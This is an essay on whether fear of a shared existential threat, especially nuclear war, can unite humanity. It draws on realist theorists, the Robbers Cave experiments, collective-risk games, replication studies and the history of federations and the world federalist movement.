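# Whether a shared existential threat can create a world community

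## What the realists hoped and how their hope can be tested

The idea that a common danger could turn humanity into a single community took its modern form in the argument over nuclear weapons after 1945. Surprisingly, some of the people who thought hardest about it were realists, who explain world politics mainly by states' pursuit of power and security where no authority stands above them. Reinhold Niebuhr was an American Protestant theologian who wrote about foreign policy for most of his life. Hans Morgenthau, a German-born political scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote *Politics Among Nations* (1948), a standard textbook for decades. John Herz, another émigré from Germany, coined the term "security dilemma" for the way one state's precautions frighten its neighbours into arming. All three came to doubt that separate armed states could live with the bomb forever, but they also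 knew how little those states wanted to merge. This raised the question of whether fear of annihilation could change states' minds, and people have since asked the same about climate change, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence.

An existential threat is a danger that could destroy civilization or end the human species. A world state would be one government with authority and superior force over all nations. World community is harder to define, and the realists used the phrase loosely. Strictly, it means people across nations who count one another's losses as their own, accept sacrifices for one another and obey common decisions they opposed. A taxpayer in Lyon who grumbles but pays for flood repairs in Lille belongs to a French community in this sense, though it is unclear whether she shares such a community with anyone in Lahore.

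### A state without a community

The case for a world state goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that promises without a sword behind them are only words. No higher power enforces promises between states, so each state arms itself, and sometimes they fight. Before 1945 a realist could accept that conclusion because people rebuilt after wars, but a nuclear war might leave nobody to rebuild. In *The Existentialistic Premise of the Thermonuclear Dilemma*, a graduate student's essay that relies on the historian Campbell Craig, Nøhr (2012) reduces the argument to the simple inference that without anarchy between states there is no risk of major war. Craig adds that anyone, including a realist, who trusts nuclear deterrence never to fail is a utopian.

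According to Speer's *Hans Morgenthau and the World State* (1968), Morgenthau believed that permanent peace requires a world state, but that a world government is impossible until there is a world community. He thought a sense of world community could develop only after statesmen eased the world's tensions through wiser diplomacy.

In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), Niebuhr argued that governments cannot be created by decree unless a tyrant imposes them, and that once in place they can do only a little to unite a people. Police can coerce a stubborn minority because everyone else obeys without them. If half the population sees the law as the other half's weapon, enforcing it would take an army and mean civil war. (Kenneth Waltz, a realist of the next generation, warned that an attempt at world government would invite nations to prepare for such a war.) Niebuhr thought a people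 needed what he called "social tissue" before it could have a government. In a University of Chicago dissertation comparing Niebuhr with the British scholar Martin Wight, Hoskins lists the components of this tissue as common history, language, religion and values, and reports Niebuhr's view that charters will be unstable if they go beyond what these ties can support.

He had held this view before the bomb. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), he took the collapse of the League of Nations as a warning against trusting in formulas. Sabella, in *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, stresses that the 1944 book describes a slow process in which nations are persuaded to give up power bit by bit and the great powers remain free to leave at any moment.

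The bomb arrived at a bad time for such patience. Ten weeks after Hiroshima, Niebuhr (1945) pointed out in *The Atomic Issue* that power had collected in two blocs, one Russian and one Anglo-American. He thought it would be easier to build an authority over ten roughly equal powers than over two, because two would be more deeply divided and no constitution could provide enough force to restrain either one.

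Niebuhr fits the dilemma less neatly than Morgenthau. Nøhr, following Craig, writes that both men concluded that international anarchy had to end. Hoskins finds that Niebuhr thought world government neither possible nor desirable, and that he expected any that did emerge to end in global tyranny. These readings can both be right, and much of Niebuhr's gloom in these years came from believing that the existing order would prove fatal and that its obvious replacement would be tyrannical.

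Speer disputes the claim that community must come first. Morgenthau had judged the idea of a world state by John Stuart Mill's three tests for a new form of government: whether the people would accept it, whether they would do what was needed to keep it standing, and whether they would do what it required of them. He answered no to all three. Speer objects that Mill meant these as plain questions and never required a finished society beforehand. Realists also cite the American Civil War as proof that union does not prevent war, but Speer thinks it shows a government forcing unity on people whom everything else was dividing. He also cites opinion polls from the United States and other Western countries in which between a large minority and a substantial majority, depending on the wording, favoured a world government strong enough to keep the peace. The polls are weak evidence, since nobody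 gives anything up by answering one. The historical point is stronger, though holding the American union together by force took a terrible war, which is what a world state was supposed to prevent.

### From the same death to the same loyalty

If the state needs a community and the community needs centuries, nuclear war will probably come first. Fear offered a short cut.

In the realists' reasoning, a nuclear war would spare nobody, so for the first time everyone alive faces the same destruction. A farmer in Kansas and a welder in the Urals have almost nothing else in common, but both need to avoid that war, and this interest outranks all their others because none of those would survive it. Neither can prevent the war alone, so they must act together through a power that stands over both their governments. On this view, people who act together for long enough on what matters most to each of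 them come to feel that they belong to one another, and the world state then has the community it needs.

Hardly anyone at the time wrote the argument out in full, but parts of it appeared widely. Niebuhr reported in October 1945 that scientists who had worked on the bomb hoped to use the worldwide fear of it to build a better world order, and that they worried Washington would waste the chance by bargaining with the weapon for short-term gains. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and campaigner for world federation, spoke of an "atomic solvent" that would dissolve national sovereignty.

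The most ambitious statement came much later, from Craig. Nøhr reports Craig's view that the fear of nuclear death is mankind's only true "general will", and that people can build a world state only by acting on that fear. The phrase is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, and his distinctions help to show a weakness in the argument. Rousseau separated the particular will, which is what I want for myself, from the will of all, which is the sum of such wants, and both from the general will, which aims at the good of the community as a whole. Three billion people who each want to survive make up a will of all. To form a general will, each of them would also have to care whether the others survive. The difference has little practical effect while everyone is in equal danger, but it matters once somebody finds a private way out, such as a deep shelter or a first strike that might work.

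How much of this did the three realists believe?

Niebuhr believed the least. In June 1943, with the war against Hitler still undecided, Niebuhr, in *Factors of Cohesion*, told British readers that part of what held the Allies together was fear of an obvious common peril, and that victory would scatter this force. He did not think the alliance worthless for that reason. He wanted it to become the nucleus of a wider order while it lasted, and he was willing to tolerate a good deal of great-power domination to get one. A joint Russian and Anglo-Saxon hegemony, he wrote, might be ten times as good as Nazi tyranny and still not good enough. But a world community had to grow, and he doubted that anyone could manufacture it. (Nazi Germany, it should be said, was not an existential threat in the strict sense. It was a common enemy, an outside group that threatens several parties at once, and it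 had a capital city that armies could capture.)

Two years later he wrote about a danger that no victory would remove, and he found a different fault in it. The fear of mutual annihilation ought to push nations into radical steps, he wrote, but "ultimate perils, however great" stir people's imagination less than the grudges of the moment, even petty ones. He thought even the modest gesture he favoured, an offer to give up the secret of the bomb and reopen every quarrel with Moscow, was politically out of reach because Russian conduct that autumn had angered too many people.

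Taken together, the two remarks weaken the hope from both sides. A peril vivid enough to bind people tends to be one they can defeat, and the bond ends when they do, while a permanent peril grows less vivid and people go back to hating their neighbours. Niebuhr partly saw this in 1943, when he conceded that the danger of world anarchy was less vivid than the danger of losing the war. He thought it was still plain enough to set the most thoughtful people to work, but they are a small group from which to build a world community.

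Niebuhr never dismissed fear altogether. Hoskins notes that in the second volume of *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr used the phrase "lash of fear" for the realization that civilization is finished unless it overcomes the anarchy among nations. In Hoskins's account, this fear, alongside hope, spurs strong states to consider giving up some sovereignty, which they would otherwise refuse to discuss. In his 1949 essay, Niebuhr still allowed fear that role but no larger one, arguing that the desperate need for world order does not prove that anyone can attain world government.

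Morgenthau went further, mostly because of the hydrogen bomb. *Politics Among Nations* had said that nobody could establish a world state under existing moral, social and political conditions. By the late 1950s he was writing that nationalism had had its day, and around 1960 he judged that war between great powers, the realist's last resort, had become absurd. These were large concessions from a man who had taught that states must always be ready to fight, but they concerned what reason demanded, which people did not yet feel. In his scheme, diplomacy would still create community, as statesmen settled one dispute after another until trust could grow. Fear could give them a motive to negotiate. Craig concludes, and Nøhr repeats, that Niebuhr and Morgenthau only glimpsed a new global Leviathan (Hobbes's name for the sovereign power that keeps the peace).

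Herz came closest to the full hope. In a 1957 article, and then in *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), he argued that states had been worth obeying because they could defend their people, and that bombers and missiles had ended that protection. People whose government can no longer protect them have less reason to put it first. Herz expected mankind's common interest in survival to take precedence over national interests, or at least to compete with them, and he thought an attitude he called universalism might spread from there. He hedged the claim heavily, saying the superpowers would first have to steady their rivalry by ordinary means. Universalism as he described it is also only a habit of judging policy by whether the species survives, which a person can have while refusing to pay for flood repairs in another country.

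### Afraid of whom?

The sharpest early reply to the idea that fear of atomic war would unite the nations was *World Government vs. World Community* (Fagley, 1946), published in April 1946. Fagley wrote from inside the American Protestant peace movement and shared its long-term goal of a common government over the nations, but he thought the federationists had misread the fear they were counting on. He said people feared the United States with a stock of bombs, or the Soviet Union with a future stock, rather than atomic war in general. Fear of a particular country drives people towards their own side. Fagley also argued, drawing on the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that argued for the American constitution, that past unions had formed against particular foreign powers and never against war in the abstract.

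If he was right, the short cut fails at its second step. Everyone faces the same destruction, but that danger gives each person an interest in being stronger than the rival, so more fear leads to more arms.

Fagley's evidence was necessarily thin, since he was writing only eight months into the atomic age. He observed that relations among the great powers had worsened much faster than talks on atomic control had advanced, which is true but has several possible explanations. He also thought the campaign for world government was doing damage, and cited Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, who had warned the new United Nations against voices that already called its Charter obsolete. But the Soviet Union had a veto to defend and would have disliked such talk with or without the bomb. Fear of the bomb was also bound to be unequal in 1946, when only one country had atomic weapons. Once both sides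 could destroy each other, an American and a Russian could at least dread the same event. This helps explain why Morgenthau and Herz took the idea more seriously in the late 1950s than Niebuhr had in 1945. Whether people in that later period feared the war or the enemy is an empirical question, and Fagley deserves credit for having put it in a testable form.

Niebuhr also saw some use in common dangers. He quoted with approval a church commission which held that economic and social problems threatened everyone's welfare, and that people would develop a sense of fellowship by fighting them together. On this view, the joint work creates the bond. Fear may get the work started, but only if people can work on the danger side by side, which is hard to do with an enemy's arsenal. Niebuhr had noticed the same problem with inspection. A system for checking every laboratory and mine would presuppose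 an eventual conflict, and each suspected breach would add to the mistrust the system was supposed to relieve.

Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, criticized this hope on different grounds. She granted that people everywhere feared the same thing, but asked what sort of bond this gave them. In a 1957 essay, she discussed her former teacher Karl Jaspers, who believed that modern transport and communication had made the earth one and that a worldwide solidarity was beginning to form. Arendt agreed about the technology, but she called solidarity based on fear of common destruction negative, because it gives people a danger to avoid but no common task. Worse, she suspected that people whom technology had tied to strangers with bombs might simply want to be less tied to them. She thought the natural responses to such a burden included apathy and isolationist nationalism.

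For Arendt, politics in the full sense was missing. As Mahrdt (2018) explains in *On the Indispensability of Complete Openness for the Future of Humanitas*, Arendt held that people become a political body by speaking and acting in front of one another, as distinct persons who disagree, in a public space they share. People can share a terror without doing any of this, since each of them can be afraid alone at home. She thought only a framework of universal mutual agreements could politically guarantee the fragile unity that technology had produced. This goal was deliberately more modest than the realists' world state, because she did not expect free people to hold common convictions and did not want their differences flattened.

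Fagley's and Arendt's objections are independent. If the danger has no enemy behind it, as with an asteroid, Fagley's objection does not apply, but Arendt's is unaffected.

### Two towns below a dam

Testing the hope against real dangers requires a definition of success, but writing from the period tends to blur outcomes that should be kept separate. They can be placed on a scale of four steps: shared alarm, agreement between states, a common authority that can bind them, and community. An invented case shows how far apart these steps are.

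Alder and Birch are towns on opposite banks of a river, and their people have hated each other for generations. An engineer examines the old earth dam upstream and reports that it will give way within a few years and drown both towns.

If people on both banks read the report and believe it, the result is shared alarm. They lie awake worrying, and often nothing else happens, because shared alarm doesn't require anything more.

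The two councils reach agreement when they sign a paper to split the 12 million repair cost equally. A flood would cost either town 100 million, so each council signs to protect its own town and would sign the same terms with a bank. Either council can stop paying next year, particularly if it suspects that the other would cover the whole bill rather than be flooded.

The towns have a common authority once their councils set up a dam board that can tax both towns, send inspectors anywhere and seize the property of a town that falls behind. The threat of seizure gives each town a reason to keep the bargain, but the people of Alder may still despise the people of Birch and pay only because they fear the bailiffs.

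Then, in a wet spring, the board has to open a spillway to save the dam, and the water will go through either forty houses in Birch or four hundred in Alder. The board chooses the forty, over the votes of Birch's members. Suppose Birch clears the houses without waiting for the bailiffs, and people in Alder then tax themselves to rebuild them, though no clause obliges them to. That would be community, because Birch obeyed a decision it had opposed and Alder treated Birch's loss as its own, neither of which was part of the treaty.

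The same two towns can illustrate both objections. Suppose each town has explosives buried in the dam, and the engineer reports that the wall is sound unless somebody blows it up. The flood would be just as deadly, but Alder's people would now worry about Birch. That is Fagley's objection, and it is roughly the nuclear case. Arendt's objection applies even without the explosives, because each town might well prefer to have its own high wall and never hear from the other again.

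The steps measure how far a case has gone, but a real case need not pass through them in order. Governments, for example, can reach an agreement that their publics barely notice. Speer thought that authority could come before community and help to produce it, and even Niebuhr, in Hoskins's account, accepted that institutions and fellow feeling strengthen each other as they grow. So a binding authority without community still matters a great deal, and it may keep everyone alive.

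The last step also requires that a community outlast the danger before it counts as one. Suppose the engineers replace the old dam with a concrete one that will stand for centuries. If the board then closes, and nobody in Alder helps when fire destroys half of Birch the next winter, the towns were only allies against flooding. Niebuhr applied the same test to the Allies in a remark of 1943.

The test is harder to apply to dangers that never end. As Nøhr observes, nobody can uninvent the bomb, so there may be no period after the nuclear threat to examine. Researchers can instead study lulls, when the danger remains but people have stopped thinking about it. They can also check whether the people a danger brought together help each other with unrelated losses, for example whether neighbours who united against a flood help each other after a fire.

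## Whether common danger unites people in experiments and in the founding of federations

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran an experiment with real children that resembled the story of the two towns. He had left Turkey for the United States in 1945, after being arrested for supporting the communists. In 1948 he wrote to his former doctoral adviser with a plan to set two groups of boys against each other at a summer camp and then find out what would reconcile them. He thought of the boys as a small model of nations. With his wife, Carolyn Wood Sherif, and several colleagues, he ran three such camps between 1949 and 1954. Textbooks mostly describe the last camp, but it was the first camp that tested the effect of a common enemy.

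### Three summer camps

The researchers chose the boys for being alike. All were 11 or 12, white, Protestant, middle-class and well adjusted. The researchers planned to divide them in two, let each half become a group with its own leaders and habits, and then hold a tournament with pocket knives as prizes. The groups usually went on to taunt each other and raid each other's cabins.

At the 1949 camp in Connecticut, the staff had the two hostile groups play together against an outside softball team. Bazar, in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, reports that the peace was temporary and that the boys came away with a new conflict with the third group. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961), in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, thought the method had worked but dropped it because uniting two groups against a third only widens the conflict. Both accounts can be true, and together they come close to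 what Niebuhr had said of the wartime Allies six years before the camp.

The 1953 camp, in New York State, ended before the reconciliation stage. While the conflict was still building, the boys realized that the adults were arranging it, and Sherif stopped the study. In some retellings, the boys ganged up on the experimenters, which would make this a second, accidental case of a common enemy uniting people. Bazar notes that Sherif at first admitted that the boys had found out but later blamed "unfavorable conditions", and that few people remarked on the change until Frances Cherry read his footnotes closely in 1995.

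At the 1954 camp, in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, Sherif tested what he called superordinate goals, which two groups both want but neither can reach alone. The two groups of boys, the Eagles and the Rattlers, had already burned each other's flags. The staff first tried simply bringing them together seven times, for activities including meals, films and Fourth of July firecrackers, and the last meeting ended with the boys throwing mashed potatoes at one another.

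The staff then cut off the camp's drinking water by shutting the valve on the tank, rolling two boulders over the valve and stuffing sacking into the tank's faucet. When they asked for about 25 volunteers to search the pipeline, both groups came forward, but each search party contained boys from only one group. At the tank, thirsty boys from both groups crowded round the faucet for most of an hour, lending knives and giving advice. Those who got bored with the faucet caught lizards together. When the water came, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had no canteens.

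That same evening they threw food at each other again.

One shared emergency did very little, as Sherif and colleagues say, but a series of them seems to have worked. The boys wanted to see *Treasure Island* and the camp could not pay the whole rental, so they agreed that each group would put in $3.50. With 11 Rattlers and 9 Eagles, this came to 31 cents for each Rattler and 39 for each Eagle. Nobody minded, because they were still thinking as two groups making a fair bargain. Next they agreed to take turns going in first to meals. At a lake 60 miles away, a truck meant to fetch their lunch would not start, and they pulled it with their tug-of-war rope. By the end most of the boys had friends in the other group. On the way home the Rattlers bought malted milks for everybody with a $5 prize they had won in a contest against the Eagles.

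The Rattlers' purchase of the malted milks was the closest the camps came to the fourth step, community, because no rule required it. Fear had little to do with it, since thirst was merely unpleasant and missing a film was not dangerous. The result supports the church commission Niebuhr quoted, which expected fellowship to come from working side by side, more than it supports the hope that danger itself will unite people. Even the water problem was not purely a hazard, because the staff, to avoid blame, had told the boys that vandals sometimes tampered with the system.

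There are good reasons to be wary of this story. Each camp is a single case, and only one of the three reached a peace that held for even a few days. The staff who recorded that peace wanted a particular result, and they had set up both the quarrel and every condition under which it ended. They told parents to expect a "wholesome cooperative living experience" without mentioning that they planned to provoke conflict, and they never told the boys afterwards that they had been in an experiment. Gina Perry, who traced some of them for *The Lost Boys* (2018), found men who learned this only from her, and several of them attributed some lasting discomfort to the camp. None of this shows that the friendships at the lake were false.

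### What six players do with 40 euros

A boy who worked on the faucet gave up only his time, and he could see the others working. Most common dangers require money or restraint, which allows people to free-ride by leaving others to provide a benefit that they will share in anyway. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, built a game to measure how far fear overcomes free-riding.

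Six players each received 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, all six kept whatever they had not paid in. If it held less, they lost everything they had left with a probability of 90 percent in some groups, 50 percent in others and 10 percent in the rest. An equal share of the target was 20 euros per player, or 2 euros a round.

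| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | What each keeps if all pay 20 euros | What each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached 120 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 percent, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep 36 euros on average, so it was sensible to take the risk. At 50 percent, paying and gambling had the same expected return. At 90 percent, paying looked far better, yet half the groups still failed. Most of them fell just short, which is the worst way to fail because the players had already spent their money and would then probably lose the rest.

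Even when a group that misses its target has a 90 percent chance of losing its remaining money, doubt about a single stranger can be enough to make contributing a mistake. Suppose each of six players has 40 euros and the group's target is 120. If you expect the other five to pay 20 each, your 20 completes the total, and you keep 20 euros instead of an expected 4. But if you suspect that one of them will pay nothing, your 20 would bring the total to only 100. You would then have a one-in-ten chance of keeping your other 20 euros, worth 2 euros on average, whereas paying nothing would give you the same chance of keeping 40, worth 4. You could still reach the target by paying all 40, but you would have nothing left.

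There is also a greedier reason to pay nothing. If you show early that you won't pay, the other five can still reach the target by paying 24 each. They would each keep 16, much better than 4, so they have good reason to cover for you. You would then keep all 40, though several players can have the same idea at once.

People in the game contributed more when the danger was greater, which gives some support to the realists' hope. But when a near-certain loss threatened all members equally, with no enemy involved, only half of the groups succeeded, even though each had only six people.

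### When nobody knows where the edge is

Talking helps people avert a common danger, provided they know what they have to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten and let them propose a group target and make non-binding pledges of their own share before paying. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip bought gave each group member 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, every member lost 15 euros.

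Some groups knew that the danger line stood at 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss, but this made no significant difference. Groups that knew the line avoided the catastrophe in 18 of 20 games. Of the 20 groups that did not know it, 16 were certain to suffer the catastrophe, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 percent. The groups with an uncertain line proposed higher targets than those that knew it, about 167 chips against 150, but bought about half as many chips.

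One more chip costs a player 1 euro. If the line could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, that chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduces the player's expected loss by 15 cents, one percent of 15 euros, and the usual 5 cents brings the chip's value to its buyer up to 20 cents. The chip is worth ten times as much, 2 euros, to the group as a whole, so everyone would gain if everyone bought, but a player expects to lose 80 cents on each chip they buy.

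If the possible range is ten chips wide, each chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth 1.55 euros to the person who buys it, so a selfish player who expects the others to do their part will buy. If the range is 20 chips wide, each chip is worth 80 cents to the buyer, and the selfish player will not buy. The break-even width is 15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of escape. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group escaped. The share of players who honoured their pledges fell from 98 percent with a known threshold to 80 percent with the narrow range, 55 percent with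 the slightly wider one, and 18 percent when the range ran from 100 to 200. The students in each case came from the same university and are unlikely to have differed much in character, so the decline reflects whether a promise was worth keeping.

The sharp drop between those two ranges does not necessarily hold under other conditions. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round version of the game in groups of five. Uncertainty made no significant difference to giving when the average danger line was 100 tokens, half of what the players owned, but reduced it when the average was 150 tokens, or three-quarters. The paper also cites evidence that people give more when the danger line is uncertain than when there is none. So uncertainty reduces giving most when safety requires a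 large share of what players own, and even then some of the threat's effect remains.

This bears on the realists' hope because the threshold for an existential catastrophe is rarely known. Nobody can say which crisis would cross it, and humanity would face a test like the students' only once. The games also leave out a factor Fagley thought decisive, since no player could gain by ruining another and none arrived with a grudge.

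### Does thinking about death make people more patriotic?

In the games, fear changes how much people pay but not their loyalties. Terror management theory, an influential school of psychology, predicts that fear should change loyalties too, in a way that would hinder a world community. It holds that people manage their fear of death by clinging to the values of their own culture, so a reminder of death makes them warmer towards those who share these values and colder towards critics and foreigners. If that is right, a threat to everyone alive would make many people more patriotic.

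For years the evidence looked strong. Researchers reported the effect in several hundred studies, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues put its average size at 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. In a classic 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about their own deaths and then judge two essays, one praising the United States and one attacking it. Writing about death increased the students' preference for the writer who praised their country.

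The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* repeated that experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. Some laboratories followed a protocol that the original authors had helped to write, and others designed their own, so that nobody could blame a failure on the replicators' lack of skill. Neither version reproduced the finding. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. Researchers can disagree about which laboratories to include in the results. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* repeated the analysis under many inclusion rules, and most versions gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more attempts, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, which also failed to raise patriotism.

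Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, presents results from 22 laboratories in 11 countries in which the standard writing exercise brought death-related thoughts to mind, most strongly when the test followed immediately. The weaker step is therefore the later one, from thinking about death to uniting with one's group. A few minutes of writing is far less frightening than an air raid, so these failures do not show that real terror has no effect on patriotism. But they do mean that the older experiments are not a sound basis for predicting how humanity would respond to the threat of extinction.

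The same caution applies to a more hopeful finding. Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, and colleagues reported in 2012 that when people who had been thinking about death then imagined a global climate disaster, rather than a local one, their support for war fell or their support for peacemaking rose. One of these studies took place in a difficult setting, among Arab citizens of Israel during the fighting in Gaza in 2009. The result suggests that a danger's scope matters as well as its severity. But it depends on reminders of death, and *Many Labs 4* did not find that such reminders affect loyalty. The studies also measured attitudes only a few minutes later, and people whose support for war has fallen can still refuse to pay for a dam that protects strangers.

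### Federations and the enemies that made them

States have sometimes merged voluntarily under a common authority, as the realists wanted. William Riker, an American political scientist, surveyed the federations founded since the late eighteenth century in *Federalism* (1964) and concluded that each began as a bargain between politicians who proposed the union and politicians who accepted it. Those who proposed it wanted to extend their control over territory, usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat, and could not do so by conquest. Those who accepted gave up some independence because they also saw an outside threat, or wanted a share in some outside gain. Riker considered both motives necessary but did not claim that they were sufficient. Many neighbouring states that feared an outside threat have formed an alliance instead of a federation.

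Riker's rule is a little too easy to satisfy. Almost any group of states at almost any date has had something to fear, and because he counts opportunity as well as threat, it is hard to imagine a case that would refute him. Australia federated in 1901 while the British navy still protected it. Some colonists worried about Germany, France and Japan, but many also wanted to end tariffs between the colonies, and the rule gives no way to tell which mattered more.

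The American case fits him better than most. The *Federalist Papers*, in which its founders argued their case to the public and on which Fagley relied, name many foreign rivals. John Jay wrote in the fourth that Britain shut Americans out of the St Lawrence and Spain shut them out of the Mississippi. In the twenty-fifth, Alexander Hamilton argued that British, Spanish and Indian territories "encircle the Union from Maine to Georgia" rather than touching only a few exposed states. He concluded that the danger was common, though in different degrees, and that the states should therefore pay for defence out of a common treasury. He had to make this argument because New York was more exposed than most states and, without a union, would have had to bear the cost of forts that also sheltered its neighbours.

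Fagley's reading is incomplete. In the sixth, seventh and eighth Federalist papers, Hamilton warned that if the states stayed separate, they would fight one another over land, trade and debts, and would end up with standing armies and less liberty. That is very nearly a fear of war in general. It was part of the case for union, though nobody can tell how persuasive it would have been without the fear of Britain and Spain.

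Jay also assumed a unity that the world lacks. In the second paper he described Americans as one people with the same ancestors, language and religion, who had fought a long war side by side. This description left out enslaved people and many Germans and Dutch. Although the states had shared an enemy and had a fair amount of Niebuhr's social tissue, they largely stopped paying what Congress asked of them once the war was over, and the central government gained the power to tax only through a new constitution.

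Joseph Parent, in *Uniting States* (2011), set stricter conditions than Riker's. He argues that states unite voluntarily only as a last resort, when a threat is severe, affects them all about equally and has no end in sight. A severe but brief danger produces an alliance, and a danger that falls mainly on one state tempts the others to leave it to cope alone. Even under the right kind of threat, leaders have to win over their publics, and a crisis helps them do it. Parent's successful cases are the United States and Switzerland, while Sweden–Norway and Gran Colombia are unions that later dissolved. The Swiss constitution of 1848 followed a short civil war, so calling that union voluntary is debatable. Two lasting successes are a small basis for generalizing, but the conditions help explain a good deal, including the weakness of wartime alliances. At first sight a nuclear war or an engineered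 plague meets all three conditions, but the threats Parent studied came from outside the uniting states, whereas these would come from within the world community.

States can also stop fighting without uniting. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), Karl Deutsch and colleagues studied "security communities", groups of people who confidently expect to settle their disputes without war. Some of these had merged under one government. Others, such as Norway and Sweden after they separated in 1905, or the United States and Canada, had kept their own governments and stopped preparing to fight each other. Deutsch's team found that this looser kind was easier to reach and to keep.

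They concluded that a foreign military threat had sometimes helped but had not been essential. Its effects tended to fade, and it produced temporary alliances more often than permanent unions. The looser communities needed compatible political values, governments that could respond to one another's needs without resorting to force, and the ability to predict one another's behavior. Full unions needed more, including a good deal of movement and communication among ordinary people.

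Riker and Deutsch were mostly explaining different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Riker asked why politicians sign a constitution, and Deutsch asked why peoples who could fight no longer consider it. A threat may well persuade politicians to sign without doing much for relations between their peoples afterwards. A security community is also less than the world community that Niebuhr or Morgenthau required. Norwegians and Swedes could be sure of peace without paying for each other's flood repairs. Still, if the main aim is to prevent nuclear war, confident peace between separate states would be enough, and Deutsch's evidence is that neighbours have achieved it without a common external threat.

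### No one left outside

Humanity as a whole differs from these cases most obviously in having no outsiders. The softball team came from somewhere else, and the British and Spanish colonies lay beyond the American frontier. A threat to everyone can't come from an outside group, so any human enemy would be among the people who are supposed to unite. Psychologists have tried using robots as the outsiders. The lack of an outside enemy rules out the route by which federations have usually formed, though Robbers Cave and the threshold games suggest that people can also cooperate against a shared problem that involves no enemy.

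The number of players also matters. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, ten players could tolerate uncertainty of about 16 chips around a threshold of 150, or roughly a tenth. If the game were extended to 190 countries on the same terms for each player, the threshold would rise to 2,850 chips, but the tolerable uncertainty would still be about 16, or around half of one percent. Success among ten students therefore does not automatically carry over to larger groups. Real countries are unequal, however, and the calculation is less discouraging where two or three of them cause most of a danger.

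The boys also had the advantage of living under a government. The adults at Robbers Cave fed them, drove the trucks and stopped the worst fights, so neither group had to fear that the other would use a truce to destroy it. Sherif asked for something similar for nations. In notes from 1966 that Bazar reproduces, he called for a world organization able to punish even the mightiest states, and added that it would have "certain prerequisites", which Niebuhr would have agreed with.

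The camp staff could also stage another problem, such as a truck breakdown, when they needed one. The two groups of boys became friends after a series of shared problems, each solvable within hours, and even then Sherif and colleagues had trouble finding enough of them. After the film, they could think of nothing else at the camp that both groups would want badly enough, so they kept the groups apart for a day and then drove everyone to the lake. Nobody spaces out the dangers humanity faces in this way or makes sure in advance that cooperation can overcome them.

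## Nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2026

For four years after Hiroshima the United States was the only nuclear power, and it had only nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. These could have burned many cities but could not have ended civilization, so the danger did not yet meet the definition of an existential threat. People feared that the Soviet Union would build a bomb and that war would follow. The campaign for a world state was strongest in these years, while the fear was new and before the arsenals grew.

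### Three dollars a year for a world government

A 1946 Gallup poll asked Americans whether their country should join in abolishing national armed forces and leaving an international police force to keep the peace. Yoder reports in *The United World Federalists* that 52 percent said yes and 24 percent said no. Support seemed even higher among candidates for Congress. Of the 65 who answered a questionnaire that year, 53 approved of turning the United Nations into a federation that made laws by majority vote, though candidates who dismissed the idea may not have replied.

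Five campaigning groups, with about 18,000 members between them, merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists. By 1949 the organization had 45,000 members, each paying three dollars a year, in 720 chapters. Connecticut voters backed its position by 130,548 to 11,467 in a referendum in autumn 1948. Sixteen state legislatures had passed resolutions of support by then, and 22 senators and more than a hundred representatives sponsored a resolution that would have made world federation an official goal of American foreign policy. In June 1949, 8,000 people came to a rally at Madison Square Garden in New York.

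Two months later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In 1952 the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, which was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The movement's membership was still around 40,000 in 1951, but within five years it had fallen to about 17,000. If fear of the weapon itself had driven the movement, membership should have grown after the Soviet test, especially once both countries had the hydrogen bomb.

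Yoder blames the anti-communist panic of the early 1950s and the federalists' timid response to it. Patriotic societies told a Senate committee in 1950 that the organization was subversive, and state legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions. The federalists responded by stressing their loyalty to the United States. Their president said they barred communists from membership. In 1951 they endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union would not join, although their first assembly had rejected anyone who welcomed that prospect. Norman Cousins, who had written of the "atomic solvent", told a hostile questioner that his real flag was the American one, and Cord Meyer, the organization's first president, joined the CIA.

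Yoder thinks the federalists should have kept to their original message, but that probably wouldn't have saved them while American soldiers were fighting communist armies in Korea. Events fit Fagley's 1946 prediction rather well. As the danger grew, Americans became more afraid of the Soviet Union, and an organization that proposed sharing a government with it looked disloyal.

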